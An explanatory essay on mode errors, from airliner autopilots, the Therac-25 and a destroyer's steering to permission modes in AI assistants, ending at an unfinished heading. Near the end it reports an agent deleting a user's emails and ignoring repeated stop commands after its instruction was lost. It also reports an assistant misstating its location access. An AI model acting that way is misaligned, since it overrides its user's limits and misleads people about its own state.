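The experiment shows that pilots can use the system competently in everyday flying and still have serious gaps in their understanding of it that they don't know about. It doesn't show how much each cause matters, because the researchers didn't vary the displays or the training. Its failure rates also don't apply to ordinary flights, because the researchers chose hard situations, many of the tests were questions rather than manoeuvres, and a real crew has a second pilot to catch mistakes.

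### One number for two descents

Pilots of the Airbus A320 could set a descent as a flight path angle, in degrees, or as a vertical speed, in feet per minute. They used the same knob and small window for both, and switched between them with a push-button. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) reports that the original window showed "-32" for both a 3.2-degree descent and a descent at 3,200 feet per minute. Pilots could tell which it was only from the letters FPA or VS.

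The two descents are very different. At 140 knots, a typical approach speed, an aircraft covers about 14,180 feet per minute. On a 3.2-degree path it therefore descends at

14,180 × tan(3.2°) ≈ 790 feet per minute.

A pilot who sets 32 in the wrong mode will go down about four times as fast as intended.

Johnson and Pritchett tested whether pilots would notice that the autopilot was in the wrong mode. They recruited 12 airline pilots, who averaged 9,800 flight hours, for a simulator study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The pilots thought they were testing a new way of landing in poor visibility. On each approach, the pilot called out settings for an experimenter acting as co-pilot to enter, and watched for the runway through a head-up display, a sheet of glass that shows flight data over the view ahead. The first three approaches were normal. On the fourth, the experimenter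 secretly selected vertical speed mode instead of flight path angle mode.

One pilot noticed the steep nose-down attitude at once and asked for the correct mode. Another took manual control in time, after losing about 1,500 feet. Six took over too late, after losing about 2,800 feet, when they were about 500 feet above the ground. The remaining four never took over, and the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

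All 12 pilots remarked on the high descent rate, which the head-up display showed as a number, but only one worked out why the aircraft was descending so fast. Many hesitated because they were confused or believed that the angle they had asked for required such a descent. Some asked for speed brakes or a slightly shallower angle, which treated the symptoms without changing the mode. Only two noticed the mode letters, both after they had acted.

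The experimenter selected the wrong mode, so the experiment measures how well pilots notice such an error, not how often they make it. The pilots were also new to the A320's panel, the flight path angle mode and the head-up display. Johnson and Pritchett expected a trained crew of two to notice the error sooner.

### The crash near Strasbourg

On 20 January 1992, the two trained pilots of an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg at night and in cloud failed to notice that it was descending too fast. It flew into a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) found that the aircraft had been descending at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800.

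The investigators couldn't be certain why the aircraft descended so fast. They thought it "quite probable" that the crew had confused the two modes or entered a wrong value. They couldn't rule out a fault in the control panel, but considered it very improbable. Their account of the display differs slightly from Johnson and Pritchett's. They say the panel showed 3.3 for the angle and 33 for the vertical speed, so the two numbers differed by a decimal point.

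The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's report describes how the panel's design made this mistake easy to make. To start a descent, a pilot was supposed to choose the mode with a button in the middle of the panel, turn a knob on the right to set the value, and then pull the knob. Turning the knob led naturally to pulling it, but a pilot who was interrupted could easily forget to choose the mode first. The numbers were three times as large as the letters that identified the mode. The manufacturer taught pilots to check every selection on their main flight display, but that display didn't show the selected angle or vertical speed.

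The crew were also busy. They had changed their planned approach late and found themselves to one side of the correct track. Suddenly they had to correct their course, prepare the aircraft for landing and start the descent. Both pilots concentrated on the course. The co-pilot should have announced mode changes six times during the descent and final phase, but never did. The captain had only 162 hours of experience on the A320, and the co-pilot only 61.

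Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain used the airbrakes. He had evidently noticed that the speed was too high, but like some of the pilots in the later experiment, he responded to the speed rather than its cause. The investigators thought he was probably almost completely confident that the autopilot was doing what he had asked, a kind of complacency people can also show towards other machines.

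Pilots had mixed up the two modes before. Johnson and Pritchett describe similar incidents on approaches to Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990. Both crews recovered. At Gatwick, a warning system alerted the pilots to their dangerous descent, but the Strasbourg aircraft didn't have one.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall while landing in San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 307 people aboard died. In this case the pilot changed the mode on purpose, but the change had an effect he didn't intend. The following sequence of events comes from *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, and *Operational Factors*, a set of slides by one of the board's investigators.

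1. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the normal path. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, but didn't announce it.
2. In that mode, the aircraft heads for the altitude selected on the panel. The aircraft was below this altitude, so it began to climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
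4. This switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it doesn't control airspeed. Neither the pilot flying, the instructor monitoring him nor the observer in the cockpit noticed.
5. The pilot pushed the nose down. At 500 feet, the falling airspeed had just reached the correct 137 knots, but the levers were still at idle. The aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. Under the airline's rules the crew should have abandoned the landing, but they continued.
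6. At about 200 feet, they realised they were too low and too slow. They tried to climb away only below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do it.

Step 4 is an indirect mode change. The pilot responded sensibly to the unwanted climb, but his action had a second effect that he didn't know about.

The pilots could have undone that effect by turning off both of their flight directors, which display guidance on where to point the aircraft. With the autopilot disconnected, this would have reset the autothrottle to a mode that controls speed. Some crews had an informal habit of turning both off and then one back on, but on this flight the two were never off at the same time. According to the NTSB, the Boeing 777 crew manuals didn't mention this way of resetting the autothrottle. A pilot couldn't have guessed from the name "flight director" that the switch affected airspeed.

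### Crew or design?

The NTSB identified the crew's errors as the probable cause. They mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated the automatic speed control, failed to monitor their speed and waited too long to abandon the landing. One contributing factor was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately. Others were fatigue, poor communication and weak supervision by the instructor.

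Christopher Hart, the acting chairman of the NTSB, said that the crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted" (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NTSB*, 2014). But he also thought designers had a duty to minimise surprises, according to a copy of the board's press release that the forum user A Life Aloft (2014) posted.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, heard designers say after earlier incidents that the system had "performed as designed" or that some people didn't understand it. Other people blamed too much automation. Woods and Sarter reject both explanations and blame poor coordination between people and machines. They argue that surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediately preceding command, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback is weak. They also found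 that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's unexpected behaviour rather than the mode display, and this may leave them too little time to recover.

All three conditions seem to have been present on flight 214. They don't excuse the crew, who only needed to watch the airspeed indicator in front of them, and that failure is decisive in judging the crew's conduct. But the hidden link between the levers and the autothrottle deserves at least as much attention when the aim is to prevent another accident, because every 777 crew has to deal with it.

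The French investigators at Strasbourg reasoned similarly. They severely criticised the crew's cross-checking, but the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's report says that such lapses could recur whatever the level of training. It therefore recommends changing the display as well as the training.

### Did training or redesign help?

In *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2008), the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US industry and government group, compared the automation policies of 16 airlines with reports of what had gone wrong in flight. The team assembled 480 incident and accident reports from US airlines and studied 50 recent ones in detail. In all 50, the pilots failed to get the aircraft back on its intended path promptly. In nearly all, they didn't understand what the automation was doing or how to use it to correct the error. The two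 root causes, according to the team, were inadequate training and system knowledge, and automation that unexpectedly didn't suit the pilots' situation.

The 50 reports can't reliably show how often pilots recover, because a crew that notices a wrong mode and corrects it within seconds may never file a report. They are more useful for showing what goes wrong once a crew is confused. When pilots switched to a different level of automation to fix a problem, they often made it worse. The most common airline policy told crews to use whichever level best suited the task, but this advice is good only if the crew knows what the current level is doing.

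The Commercial Aviation Safety Team recommended a simpler rule. If the aircraft isn't doing what the crew want, they should switch to more direct control, and if necessary turn all the automation off and fly by hand. Flight 214 shows why "all" matters, since the pilot turned off the autopilot but not the autothrottle. Five years earlier, the review had warned about nearly the same combination, describing crews who flew by hand while an automatic thrust mode was still working against them.

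The review also recommended that pilots confirm each input with each other and then watch the mode display. It says such routines have been shown to help, but gives no figures for this. They would address a failure in both accidents, where neither crew announced the crucial mode change. But Air Inter already required the co-pilot to call out mode changes, so the rule alone wasn't enough.

Experience seems to prevent some errors but not others. In Sarter and Woods's experiment, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Nine of the experienced pilots could say what would happen if they climbed too steeply in vertical speed mode, but none of the trainees could. However, the groups differed greatly on only three of the set tasks, and the aborted takeoff wasn't one of them. Pilots learn from experience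 about situations that come up often, and they rarely have to abort a takeoff at 40 knots.

Extra training could cover the rare situations, but training managers told Woods and Sarter that they didn't have time to teach the whole system. They taught a few basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. After flight 214, the NTSB argued for more flying by hand. Asiana's policy had been to use automation as much as possible, and the pilot flying was experienced but lacked some critical flying skills. More flying by hand would help a pilot recover from a mode error, but it might not help them understand it.

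Airbus redesigned the A320's display so that a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute now appears as "-3300" instead of "-33", according to *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) account of the Strasbourg crash. This must make the two settings easier to tell apart, but the FAA doesn't compare error rates before and after the change. The new display should help most while a pilot is looking at the panel to enter a value. It may help less once the pilot has looked away, as the pilots in Johnson and Pritchett's study had. Most of them didn't recognise the wrong mode, even though their head-up display showed the full four-digit descent rate. Formal checks, which search a design mathematically for mode problems, could find some of these problems before anyone flies the aircraft.

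The strongest evidence that a design change saved lives comes from the ground proximity warning system, which doesn't depend on pilots understanding modes. It sounds an alarm when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, whatever the reason. The FAA reports that in the five years before the United States required it, an average of 2.8 airliners a year flew into the ground while under control. From 1975 through 1989 there were eight such accidents, or about one every two years. Other changes in aviation may account for some of that decline, and many of the earlier crashes had nothing to do with modes.

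With suitable procedures, such an alarm would have sounded 18 seconds before the impact at Strasbourg. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's investigators thought the crew would very likely have responded, but didn't conclude that this would have saved the aircraft. Air Inter had tested early versions of the system in the 1970s and rejected it, partly because they gave too many false alarms. It installed the system on its entire fleet in the year of the crash.

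## Do mode errors happen outside the cockpit, and what prevents them?

Mode errors can happen with any machine in which one control has several functions, and they have contributed to accidents with ships and cars. A related failure, in which the screen shows the wrong mode, killed radiotherapy patients. The best-supported way to prevent mode errors is to make the mode last only while the user holds a control down. Sounds and screen colours have also reduced errors in experiments. After accidents, manufacturers and navies mostly base their changes on reasoning about what went wrong, and that reasoning has sometimes been mistaken.

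### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. For each treatment, a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times more beam current than electron treatment, because the equipment that produced and evened out the X-rays absorbed so much of it. If the machine fired that current with the wrong equipment in place, the patient could receive a lethal dose. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

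On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing to give a man electron treatment on his back. Most patients had X-rays, so she typed "x" out of habit. She noticed the slip, moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e", and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready, so she turned it on.

The screen showed electron mode, and she believed the machine was in it, but only part of the machine was. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets. She finished her correction within that time, so the routine that set the beam missed it, while the routine that positioned the turntable read the corrected entry. The turntable and beam were therefore in different modes, and the software didn't check for this. The man received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180,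 and died five months later. Within three weeks of his accident, the same operator made and corrected the same slip, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

A different software fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The operator had put the turntable in the position that uses a light to show where the beam will land, then gave the command to return it to the treatment position. He believed it had moved, and the console showed "beam ready". But the turntable was still in the light position when the beam came on at full energy. The program used a variable to record whether the turntable still needed to be checked, with zero meaning that no check was needed. It added one to the variable on every pass, but the variable could hold numbers only up to 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. The operator had given his command at the moment of a rollover,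 so the program skipped the check.

Operators could not have prevented these first doses by paying more attention to the screen. In the crash near Strasbourg, by contrast, the panel showed the active mode and the pilots missed it.

The interface also had faults. Operators had complained that entering a treatment took too long, so the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), let them copy values by pressing return. This made it easy to finish a correction within eight seconds. When the machine stopped after the overdose in Tyler, it displayed "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals didn't explain. It also wrongly showed that the patient had received 6 units of radiation out of 202, because the intense beam had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator pressed P to proceed, as she usually did after a pause, and the patient, who was getting up to find help, felt a second shock.

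Operators pressed P out of habit because the machine stopped so often. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue" in the accidents. That seems right for the initial overdoses, which came from the software and the lack of independent safeguards. But in both Tyler and Yakima, a patient received a second burst because the interface let the operator restart the machine with one key, without learning what had gone wrong.

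### The destroyer John S. McCain

Early on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain was heading for Singapore through one of the world's busiest straits. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at once, so he ordered a second sailor, at a station called the lee helm, to take over the throttles. According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the crew accidentally transferred the steering as well while trying to transfer the throttles on their touch screens. They also unlinked the two throttles, so that each controlled only one of the ship's propeller shafts.

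Three people then acted on wrong beliefs.

| | What he seems to have believed | What the ship was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Helmsman | The steering had failed | The steering worked, but from the lee helm |
| Lee helmsman | Pulling back one throttle would slow the ship evenly | Only the left shaft slowed, which turned the ship further left |
| Sailor at the backup steering station | He could safely take over the steering | His station was already set to 33 degrees left, so the rudder swung hard left |

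The destroyer turned across the path of a tanker, and the two ships collided five minutes after the captain's order. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

When several people share a system, one person's command can change the mode for everyone else without explanation. A person's command caused the change here, whereas an autopilot changes mode by itself when it reaches an altitude. The helmsman had no reason to expect his controls to stop working, because the order had been to move only the throttles. It was reasonable to guess at first that the steering had failed, so the crew looked for a way to restore steering that wasn't broken.

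The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as a lack of effective Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The lee helmsman was on loan from a ship with a very different console. According to the Navy's report, excerpted in gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Releases Report on Preventable USS Fitzgerald*, nobody on the bridge had proper training to use the console when the steering failed.

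Design mattered too. The steering system was in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers, and the NTSB found that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely. As with the Asiana crash, training and design both help explain what happened, since a poorly trained crew depends more on the console to show who is steering.

### Finding hidden modes in a diagram

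Asaf Degani, a researcher who studied cockpit modes, found a hidden mode in his own car. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes how he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour on a highway one rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control. He took his foot off the pedal to coast down the ramp towards a busy intersection. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control came back on, the car jolted forward, and he lost control. There were no other cars at the intersection at the time.

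Degani had developed a method with Michael Shafto and Alex Kirlik for analysing such problems. The analyst draws every state the machine can be in, with arrows showing what moves it from one state to another. The cruise control has five states.

1. Off.
2. On, with no speed set.
3. On, with a speed stored but not in use, as after the driver brakes.
4. Engaged, but overridden by the driver's foot on the gas pedal.
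5. Active, with the cruise control holding the speed.

Every arrow except the one from state 4 to state 5 needs an action by the driver at that moment, such as pressing a button or the brake. The car makes that change by itself when it slows to the set speed after the driver has released the gas pedal.

The next step is to put the driver's beliefs beside the machine's states and look for the point where they lead to different predictions.

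| Event | Cruise control | Degani's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the speed at 40 | Active | Active |
| Presses the gas pedal | Engaged, overridden | Engaged, overridden |
| Drives ten miles at 60 | Engaged, overridden | Not engaged |
| Releases the pedal at the exit | Engaged, waiting for 40 | Not engaged, so the car will coast |
| Slows to just below 40 | Active | Not engaged, so the car will keep slowing |

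His belief went wrong somewhere in the ten miles, but nothing revealed the error until the car slowed down. The car had no light to show that the cruise control was engaged, and its switches were in the same position in state 2 as in state 4. Yet when the driver releases the pedal, the car keeps slowing in state 2 but stops slowing at 40 in state 4.

This gives designers a test. At least where a wrong guess would matter, users should be able to predict what the machine will do next from what they can see and what they are doing now, without having to remember what they did earlier. The cruise control fails this test even for a driver who has memorized the whole diagram. Better training could have helped the pilots who didn't know how their autothrottle worked, but it couldn't have helped Degani tell which state his car was in, because the two states looked identical.

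Most universal remote controls fail as well. Andre and Degani describe someone watching a film on a video recorder who presses "mute" when the phone rings. Nothing happens, because the remote is still set to control the recorder, not the television, and the buttons look the same in both modes.

Newer cars have more modes to check. Many partly automated cars combine adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, with lane centring, which steers. In some of them, lane centring can switch off when it loses the lane markings while the cruise control stays on. A driver who feels the car still managing its speed may assume it's still steering too. If a dashboard symbol changes, the car technically passes the test, but the driver may not see it because they're supposed to be watching the road.

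So a design can pass the test and still be unsafe. The mode letters at Strasbourg would have passed, and so would the Therac-25's screen if the analyst had assumed it was accurate. The published example also starts from an incident that had already happened, which is easier than finding a problem in advance. The method is an easy way to find missing information, but it doesn't show whether people will notice that information once it's there.

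### Sounds, colours and pedals

In 1986, the psychologist Andrew Monk made each keystroke play a sound that depended on the current mode, and mode errors fell by a third. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) report this result in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* and point out that the sound came only with a keystroke. Someone returning from an interruption would therefore have to press a key, perhaps the wrong one, before hearing which mode was on. A continuous tone might avoid this problem.

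Sound has also reduced mode errors in drawing programs, where the selected tool is a mode and the menu that shows it is often away from where the user is looking. In *The design and evaluation of a sonically-enhanced tool palette*, Brewster and Clarke used short sounds to indicate the current tool and any change of tool, and people did significantly fewer tasks with the wrong tool.

Sellen and colleagues compared a visual signal with a physical one in a simplified version of vi, a text editor in which the letter keys move the cursor in one mode and type text in the other. Twelve experienced vi users and 12 newcomers had to insert a word after every capitalised word in a document. Every three to six seconds, a second computer beeped and they had to turn to it and click on a number, which made it easy to forget the editor's mode.

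Everyone did the task in four ways. They switched to typing mode either by pressing a key or by holding down a foot pedal, and the whole screen either turned dark pink in that mode or stayed white.

Both the pedal and the pink screen significantly reduced mode errors, but the pedal had the larger effect. It accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the number of errors, depending on how strictly the researchers counted them, compared with 4% to 5% for the colour. For the experienced users, the pink screen helped when they switched modes with a key, but made no further difference when they had the pedal. People also resumed editing sooner after an interruption when they used the pedal, which suggests that they spent less time working out which mode they were in. The colour did not significantly affect how soon they resumed.

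That's disappointing for visual signals, since a whole screen turning pink is much more noticeable than the small label most software uses. Experience didn't seem to help either. The experts made slightly more mode errors than the newcomers, though the difference could have been chance. Sellen and colleagues suggest that experts can be less careful because they fix their mistakes quickly. That may be fine in a text editor, but it's a bad habit when using a machine whose actions can't be undone.

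The held pedal reduced mode errors because people had to keep it pressed, not because using a foot left their hands free. Sellen and colleagues separated these explanations by testing 15 more vi experts with a key, the same held pedal, and a latching pedal, which they pressed once to start typing mode and again to leave it. The held pedal led to far fewer mode errors than either alternative. On the stricter count, the latching pedal was no better than the key.

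### Why a held mode is hard to forget

People holding a pedal down can feel which mode they are in, so they don't have to remember it or check the screen. If they get distracted and relax their foot, the mode ends. With a latching pedal or a key, the mode stays on after they've stopped thinking about it.

In Degani's terms, the held pedal passes the test without a display, because the user's current action determines the mode. A latching pedal feels the same in both modes once the user lets go.

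In the key condition, the experts often pressed Escape when they were already out of typing mode, just to make sure. This did no harm because Escape always led to the same mode, whereas an extra press of the latching pedal would have put them in the wrong one. Claude Code's Shift+Tab shortcut has the same drawback as the pedal because it cycles through the permission modes. A separate key for the most cautious mode would avoid this.

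Degani's accident is compatible with the pedal experiments, even though he held the gas pedal down for ten miles to override the cruise control and still forgot about it. Pressing the gas pedal feels the same whether or not the cruise control is engaged, so he could not tell the mode from the pedal. Releasing it also let the cruise control take over again, whereas releasing the pedal in the editor only returned the user to moving the cursor. A held control should therefore have no other function, and releasing it should leave the system in a state that is safe even if the user has forgotten everything else.

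The experiments don't establish how much of the benefit comes from holding the mode and how much from feeling that it is on. Sellen and colleagues suggest separating the two by applying pressure to a person's arm for as long as a mode lasts, with no effort required from the person. If that worked as well as holding the mode, a watch or a mouse could provide a similar signal.

Holding a control also has drawbacks. The 15 experts made 18 timing errors with the held pedal, pressing or releasing it a fraction of a second too early or late, and two with the latching pedal. Even so, 11 of them liked the held pedal best. Some people in the earlier experiment worried that their foot would get tired. A held control also doesn't work for a mode that has to continue while the user does something else, such as the permission mode of an agent that works alone for an hour.

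### Remedies drawn from accidents

Accident investigators usually can't run an experiment, so they work out a likely cause and recommend a change that would have interrupted it. How well this works depends on whether they found the right cause.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL at first wrongly suspected a faulty switch that reported the turntable's position, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the failure. It improved the switches and told hospitals that its analysis showed the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. The machine in Yakima received this improvement in September but still overdosed a patient in December.

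After the second overdose in Tyler, AECL told clinics to stop using the up-arrow key for corrections, remove its cap and tape over the contacts. This would have blocked the sequence that led to those overdoses, but it did not address the separate fault behind Yakima's 1987 accident. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter didn't describe the defect or its hazards. Without that information, an operator could easily regard the missing key as a nuisance.

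After the final repairs, any interruption related to the dose stopped the treatment completely, and operators had to re-enter all the settings before restarting. Readable messages replaced the malfunction numbers. AECL also added a foot switch that operators had to hold down while certain parts of the machine were moving. The pedal experiments later gave some support to this kind of control, although the switch was meant to prevent unwanted movement, not to remind operators of a mode.

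The most important repair was probably the addition of hardware interlocks, circuits that shut off a dangerous beam whatever the software does. The evidence for them is unusually good because an older machine, the Therac-20, had the same software editing fault that killed patients in Tyler, but it also had protective circuits. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it. A physicist there, Frank Borger, eventually traced this to the students' unusual ways of correcting entries. The students were triggering the fault, but the circuits kept the beam from turning on.

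This evidence is more convincing than an accident report alone because the same fault occurred with and without the safeguard, although it wasn't a controlled experiment. An interlock limits the harm after something has gone wrong, as the ground proximity warning does in an airliner, but it doesn't make the mode any clearer. It is therefore useful against errors nobody has thought of, provided designers can specify in advance which outcomes are unacceptable.

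The remedies for the McCain collision have less evidence behind them. Baird Maritime's *NTSB identifies insufficient training, lack of oversight in McCain collision* lists a recommendation that similar destroyers operate in a computer-assisted steering mode. This should make accidental transfers less likely, since the backup manual mode removed the safeguard. According to Professional Mariner, the Navy also announced in 2019 that it would replace its destroyers' touch-screen controls with mechanical ones. A sailor can feel the position of two levers without looking, which fits what Sellen and colleagues found about physical signals. But a lever can still feel normal when another station is in control, so mechanical controls would also need to show which station is in control.

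Designers could also remove modes altogether, but the evidence for doing so often measures something other than mode errors. In a Honeywell test that Aviation Today describes, pilots entered changes to a flight plan in about half the time with a "modeless" command language as with a modern graphical system. That's a good reason to expect a modeless design to reduce work, but the test didn't count mode errors.

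## Do users of AI assistants confuse modes?

Some users do confuse modes, but nobody seems to know how often. Researchers have counted mode errors in text editors, but there is no known controlled measurement of their rate in AI assistants. The evidence comes from news stories, bug reports and collections of incidents, which can show that a kind of confusion happens, and sometimes why. They can't show how often it happens, because nobody records the sessions in which the user had the mode right.

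### Chat and Work in September 2026

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, in July 2026. Seven weeks later, *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), called it very powerful but also "extraordinarily confusing". People who only wanted to chat could ignore Work until 22 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna in Work and Codex but not in Chat.

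The next day, TechRadar's *ChatGPT got GPT-6, but you can't use it in Chat* tried to explain this to readers. Its writer, Graham Barlow, had used ChatGPT happily without thinking much about the difference between Chat and Work, and had never used the slider that switches between them. He suspected that most readers were the same.

Someone who typed a question into Chat that week to try GPT-6 would have made a mode error, because the same question could have gone to GPT-6 in Work. A clearer indicator wouldn't have helped much, because Barlow presumably knew that Chat was on. Like the pilots who managed for years with a few familiar methods, Barlow hadn't needed to know what else depended on the mode until OpenAI changed what the choice meant.

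That gap lasted about two weeks. GPT-6 reached Chat on 7 October, according to OpenAI's release notes, but the company has since launched other models, such as GPT-6.1 Terra, in Work and Codex. In late October, users who checked OpenAI's help page on Work would still have read that GPT-6 Sol and Luna were unavailable in regular ChatGPT conversations. The desktop app also puts Chat and Work conversations in one list of recent chats, so a user returning to an old conversation may need to check which kind it is.

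This evidence shows that the product confused two professional technology writers, but not how many users sent a question to the wrong place.

### The menu and the model can disagree

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in assistant. Its modes include Ask for questions, Plan for working out what to do, and Agent for doing it. In *AI does not recognize mode switch*, a bug report about a version built in March 2026, a user made a plan and switched to Agent to carry it out, but the model kept behaving as if it were in Plan mode. This happened twice in 15 minutes, and restarting the program didn't help.

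Someone replied in the thread that this was a known issue. The menu switched, but the model still received the previous mode's instructions. The user had picked the right mode and the menu showed it, so the user hadn't made a mode error. The case is more like the Therac-25, whose screen showed the wrong state, than the crash near Strasbourg.

The bug was fairly harmless because the model did too little. If the menu were on Plan while the model still followed Agent's instructions, the model could change files that the user only wanted to discuss.

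About two weeks before that version of Cursor, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In her account, reproduced by Willison (2026), she had asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a conversation to fit the amount of text the model can handle. Her instruction was lost during compaction, and the agent started deleting emails.

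Over three minutes, Yue asked the agent what it was doing, told it not to do that, and twice told it to stop. It kept executing commands until she reached the computer it was running on. Yue called this a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her*. In aviation terms, the agent's switch from asking first to acting without asking was an indirect mode change.

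### Enforced modes and worded modes

Yue's "mode" was only a sentence, and Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, uses her case to point out that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. In an enforced mode, the software blocks forbidden actions, whatever the model produces. A worded mode is text that tells the model how to behave, and it works only as long as the model has that text and follows it.

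Users can't tell from a mode's name whether it restricts the agent's tools or only instructs the agent not to use them. Ronacher had assumed that plan mode made Claude Code's tools read-only. After inspecting the program in December 2025, Ronacher concluded in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025) that the mode was mostly a short prompt with recurring reminders not to edit anything. The editing tools were still available, and the agent seemed to use one of them to write the plan. The agent could also enter plan mode on its own, which had the same effect as the user pressing Shift+Tab.

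An undated write-up by y-agent contradicts this, describing plan mode as enforced by the permission system. It's the weaker source, but the two sources may describe different versions, and Anthropic may have changed the program since. An enforced plan mode is possible. One small open-source package, listed in the software catalogue pkg.go.dev, changes which tools the agent has when planning starts and ends, and checks each command against safety rules. Yan notes that the application does enforce other limits in Claude Code, including rules that always allow, ask about or deny particular actions, so one session can contain both limits that the application enforces and limits that it doesn't.

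On an airliner, the mode is whatever the autopilot's software is executing. Pilots can be wrong about it, and a display can show it badly, but there is only one thing to be wrong about. In an AI assistant, the mode shown on the screen, the actions the software permits and the instructions the model is following can all differ.

| | User expected | Screen showed | Software allowed | Model followed |
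|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg (probable account) | Descent by angle | Descent by vertical speed | Descent by vertical speed | No model involved |
| Cursor bug | Agent | Agent | Not reported | Plan |
| Yue's inbox | Ask before acting | Only the conversation | Deleting mail | Ask first, until compaction |

A model's statements about its own settings can be wrong, so asking it which mode it is in is not a reliable check. Snapchat's assistant, for example, once told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. The Cursor user asked the model for its mode, first in Ask and then in Agent, and after confirming each mode the model carried out the plan. The questions may have worked because they put the new mode's name into the conversation, which would have fixed the problem without verifying the setting.

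A running list of the agent's actions is better, but it can also be wrong. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports on people supervising agents through multi-step tasks. In its preliminary study, the most common agent error was a mismatch between the action listed and the one shown in the screenshot.

### The same sentence in three modes

Suppose a shop's assistant has ask, plan and agent modes, and the user types "Remove the duplicate customers" and presses Enter. (The assistant is invented.) Drawing its states, as Degani did for his cruise control, gives this:

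| Active state | What Enter does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Lists the duplicates and explains how to remove them | Ask |
| Plan | Writes a plan for deleting 40 records and shows an "Approve" button | Plan, awaiting approval |
| Plan, awaiting approval | With the button selected and nothing typed, approves the plan | Agent, which deletes the 40 records |
| Agent | Deletes the 40 records | Agent |

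The user can also switch between ask, plan and agent modes from a menu. The third row is a problem because someone in plan mode could press Enter twice, perhaps after the first press seemed to do nothing, and delete the records without reading the plan.

A user can be wrong about which of the three modes is active in six ways. Four of these mistakes do little harm. A user who expects agent mode but is in ask or plan mode gets text instead of action, and a user who confuses ask and plan modes gets the wrong sort of text. The other two mistakes are believing that the assistant is in ask mode or plan mode when it is in agent mode, and in both cases the user loses 40 records.

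If the modes are worded instructions, the table describes only what the model has been told to do. A user could know the whole table, read the menu correctly and still see the records disappear. Degani's test is whether the user can predict the machine's next action from what is visible. With these modes, passing the test also depends on the model following its instructions.

### Forty-eight configurations

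Modes also combine. An assistant with three permission modes, four effort levels, a memory switch and a web search switch has

3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 configurations.

Only one configuration of settings is active at a time, and the screen may show only part of it. Claude Code's status bar, for example, shows the permission mode. If that were the only visible setting, the same label would apply to 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations, and the user would have to remember the other settings or open a menu.

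Suppose the user is right about each of the four settings 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. They will be right about all four about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Reading one setting from the status bar raises this to about 86%.

The figure of 48 overstates the problem, because users rarely need to know every setting at once. If the software enforces the permission mode, users need to know only that mode to predict whether the assistant will delete a file without asking. If the mode is only a written instruction to the model, the other settings might matter too, because changing the effort setting could affect how reliably the model follows instructions.

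Users also can't rely on memory to know which mode they are in when vendors change the default. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that from 14 August new sessions on most plans would start in auto mode, where a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions. Someone who opened sessions with the same keystrokes on the 13th and the 15th could have got different permission modes.

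### What a collection of 695 incidents shows

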